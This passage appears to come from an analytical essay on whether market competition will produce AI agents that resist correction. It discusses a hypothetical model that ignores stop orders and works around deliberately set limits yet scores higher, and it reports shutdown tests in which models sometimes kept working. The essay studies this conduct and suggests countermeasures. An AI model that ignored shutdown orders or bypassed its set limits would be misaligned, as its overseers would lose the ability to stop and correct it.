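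The dispute supports part of the competition argument, because a company that insisted on a restriction lost a major customer and a rival took its place. But much of the pressure came from a government using its legal powers, not from cheaper or faster competitors. Anthropic also kept its restrictions, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting it, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon wanted control of the model for itself and objected that its supplier might interfere, but it did not ask for AI that no one could stop.

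### Fewer approvals and resistance to correction

The competition argument can lead to two predictions. The first is that people will approve fewer of an AI system's individual actions. This is already happening, since Claude Code's default setting no longer asks users to approve most commands. The second is that AI systems will work against operators who try to stop, change or retrain them.

The first prediction could come true without the second. An organisation decides how many actions its staff approve, but resistance depends on how the system behaves when someone tries to correct it. A trading program can sell thousands of contracts without approval and still stop as soon as the exchange blocks its orders. An agent could also ask permission for every command and still mislead the person who grants it.

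Competition can favour AI that people can correct. A company whose AI agent is sending wrong payments wants to stop it at once, so it has good reason to buy from a supplier whose agents stop reliably. Breeders have selected docile animals for thousands of years, so selection does not always favour independence. But buyers can select only for what they can observe. They see every day whether an agent finishes its work, but they may never see how it responds to an order to stop.

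Training could turn this difference into resistance. When people stop approving individual steps, developers may judge agents mainly by whether they finish their tasks. Suppose one model works around every obstacle, including limits that people set on purpose, and so finishes 50 more tasks in 1,000 than a model that stays within those limits. One task in 1,000 also includes an order to stop, which the first model ignores. If the developer counts that as one failed task, the first model still scores 49 tasks higher. Each ignored order would have to count as more than 50 failures before the model that stops scored higher.

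In shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, models sometimes carried on because their work was unfinished, which fits this account. The tests don't show whether this kind of training was the cause. A developer can also avoid the problem by testing shutdown separately and refusing to release a model that fails, however many tasks it completes. Competition makes this harder if the test delays a release while a rival goes ahead, but requiring every developer to run the test would remove that disadvantage.

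People can also lose the power to correct an agent that never resists, because stopping it becomes too expensive. Suppose an agent runs a company's finance department and may have a fault that would cost $2 million before anyone found it. While the company still has staff who can take over, stopping the agent costs $20,000, which is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 1%. After those staff have left, stopping it might cost $1 million in missed payments and emergency help, so managers would need to think a fault at least 50% likely to justify stopping it.

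If the company's rivals have also dismissed their staff, it can't easily hire experienced replacements, and rebuilding its own team would put it at a disadvantage. The agent would still obey an order to stop, but the company could seldom give one without harming its business. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar problem on the scale of whole societies.
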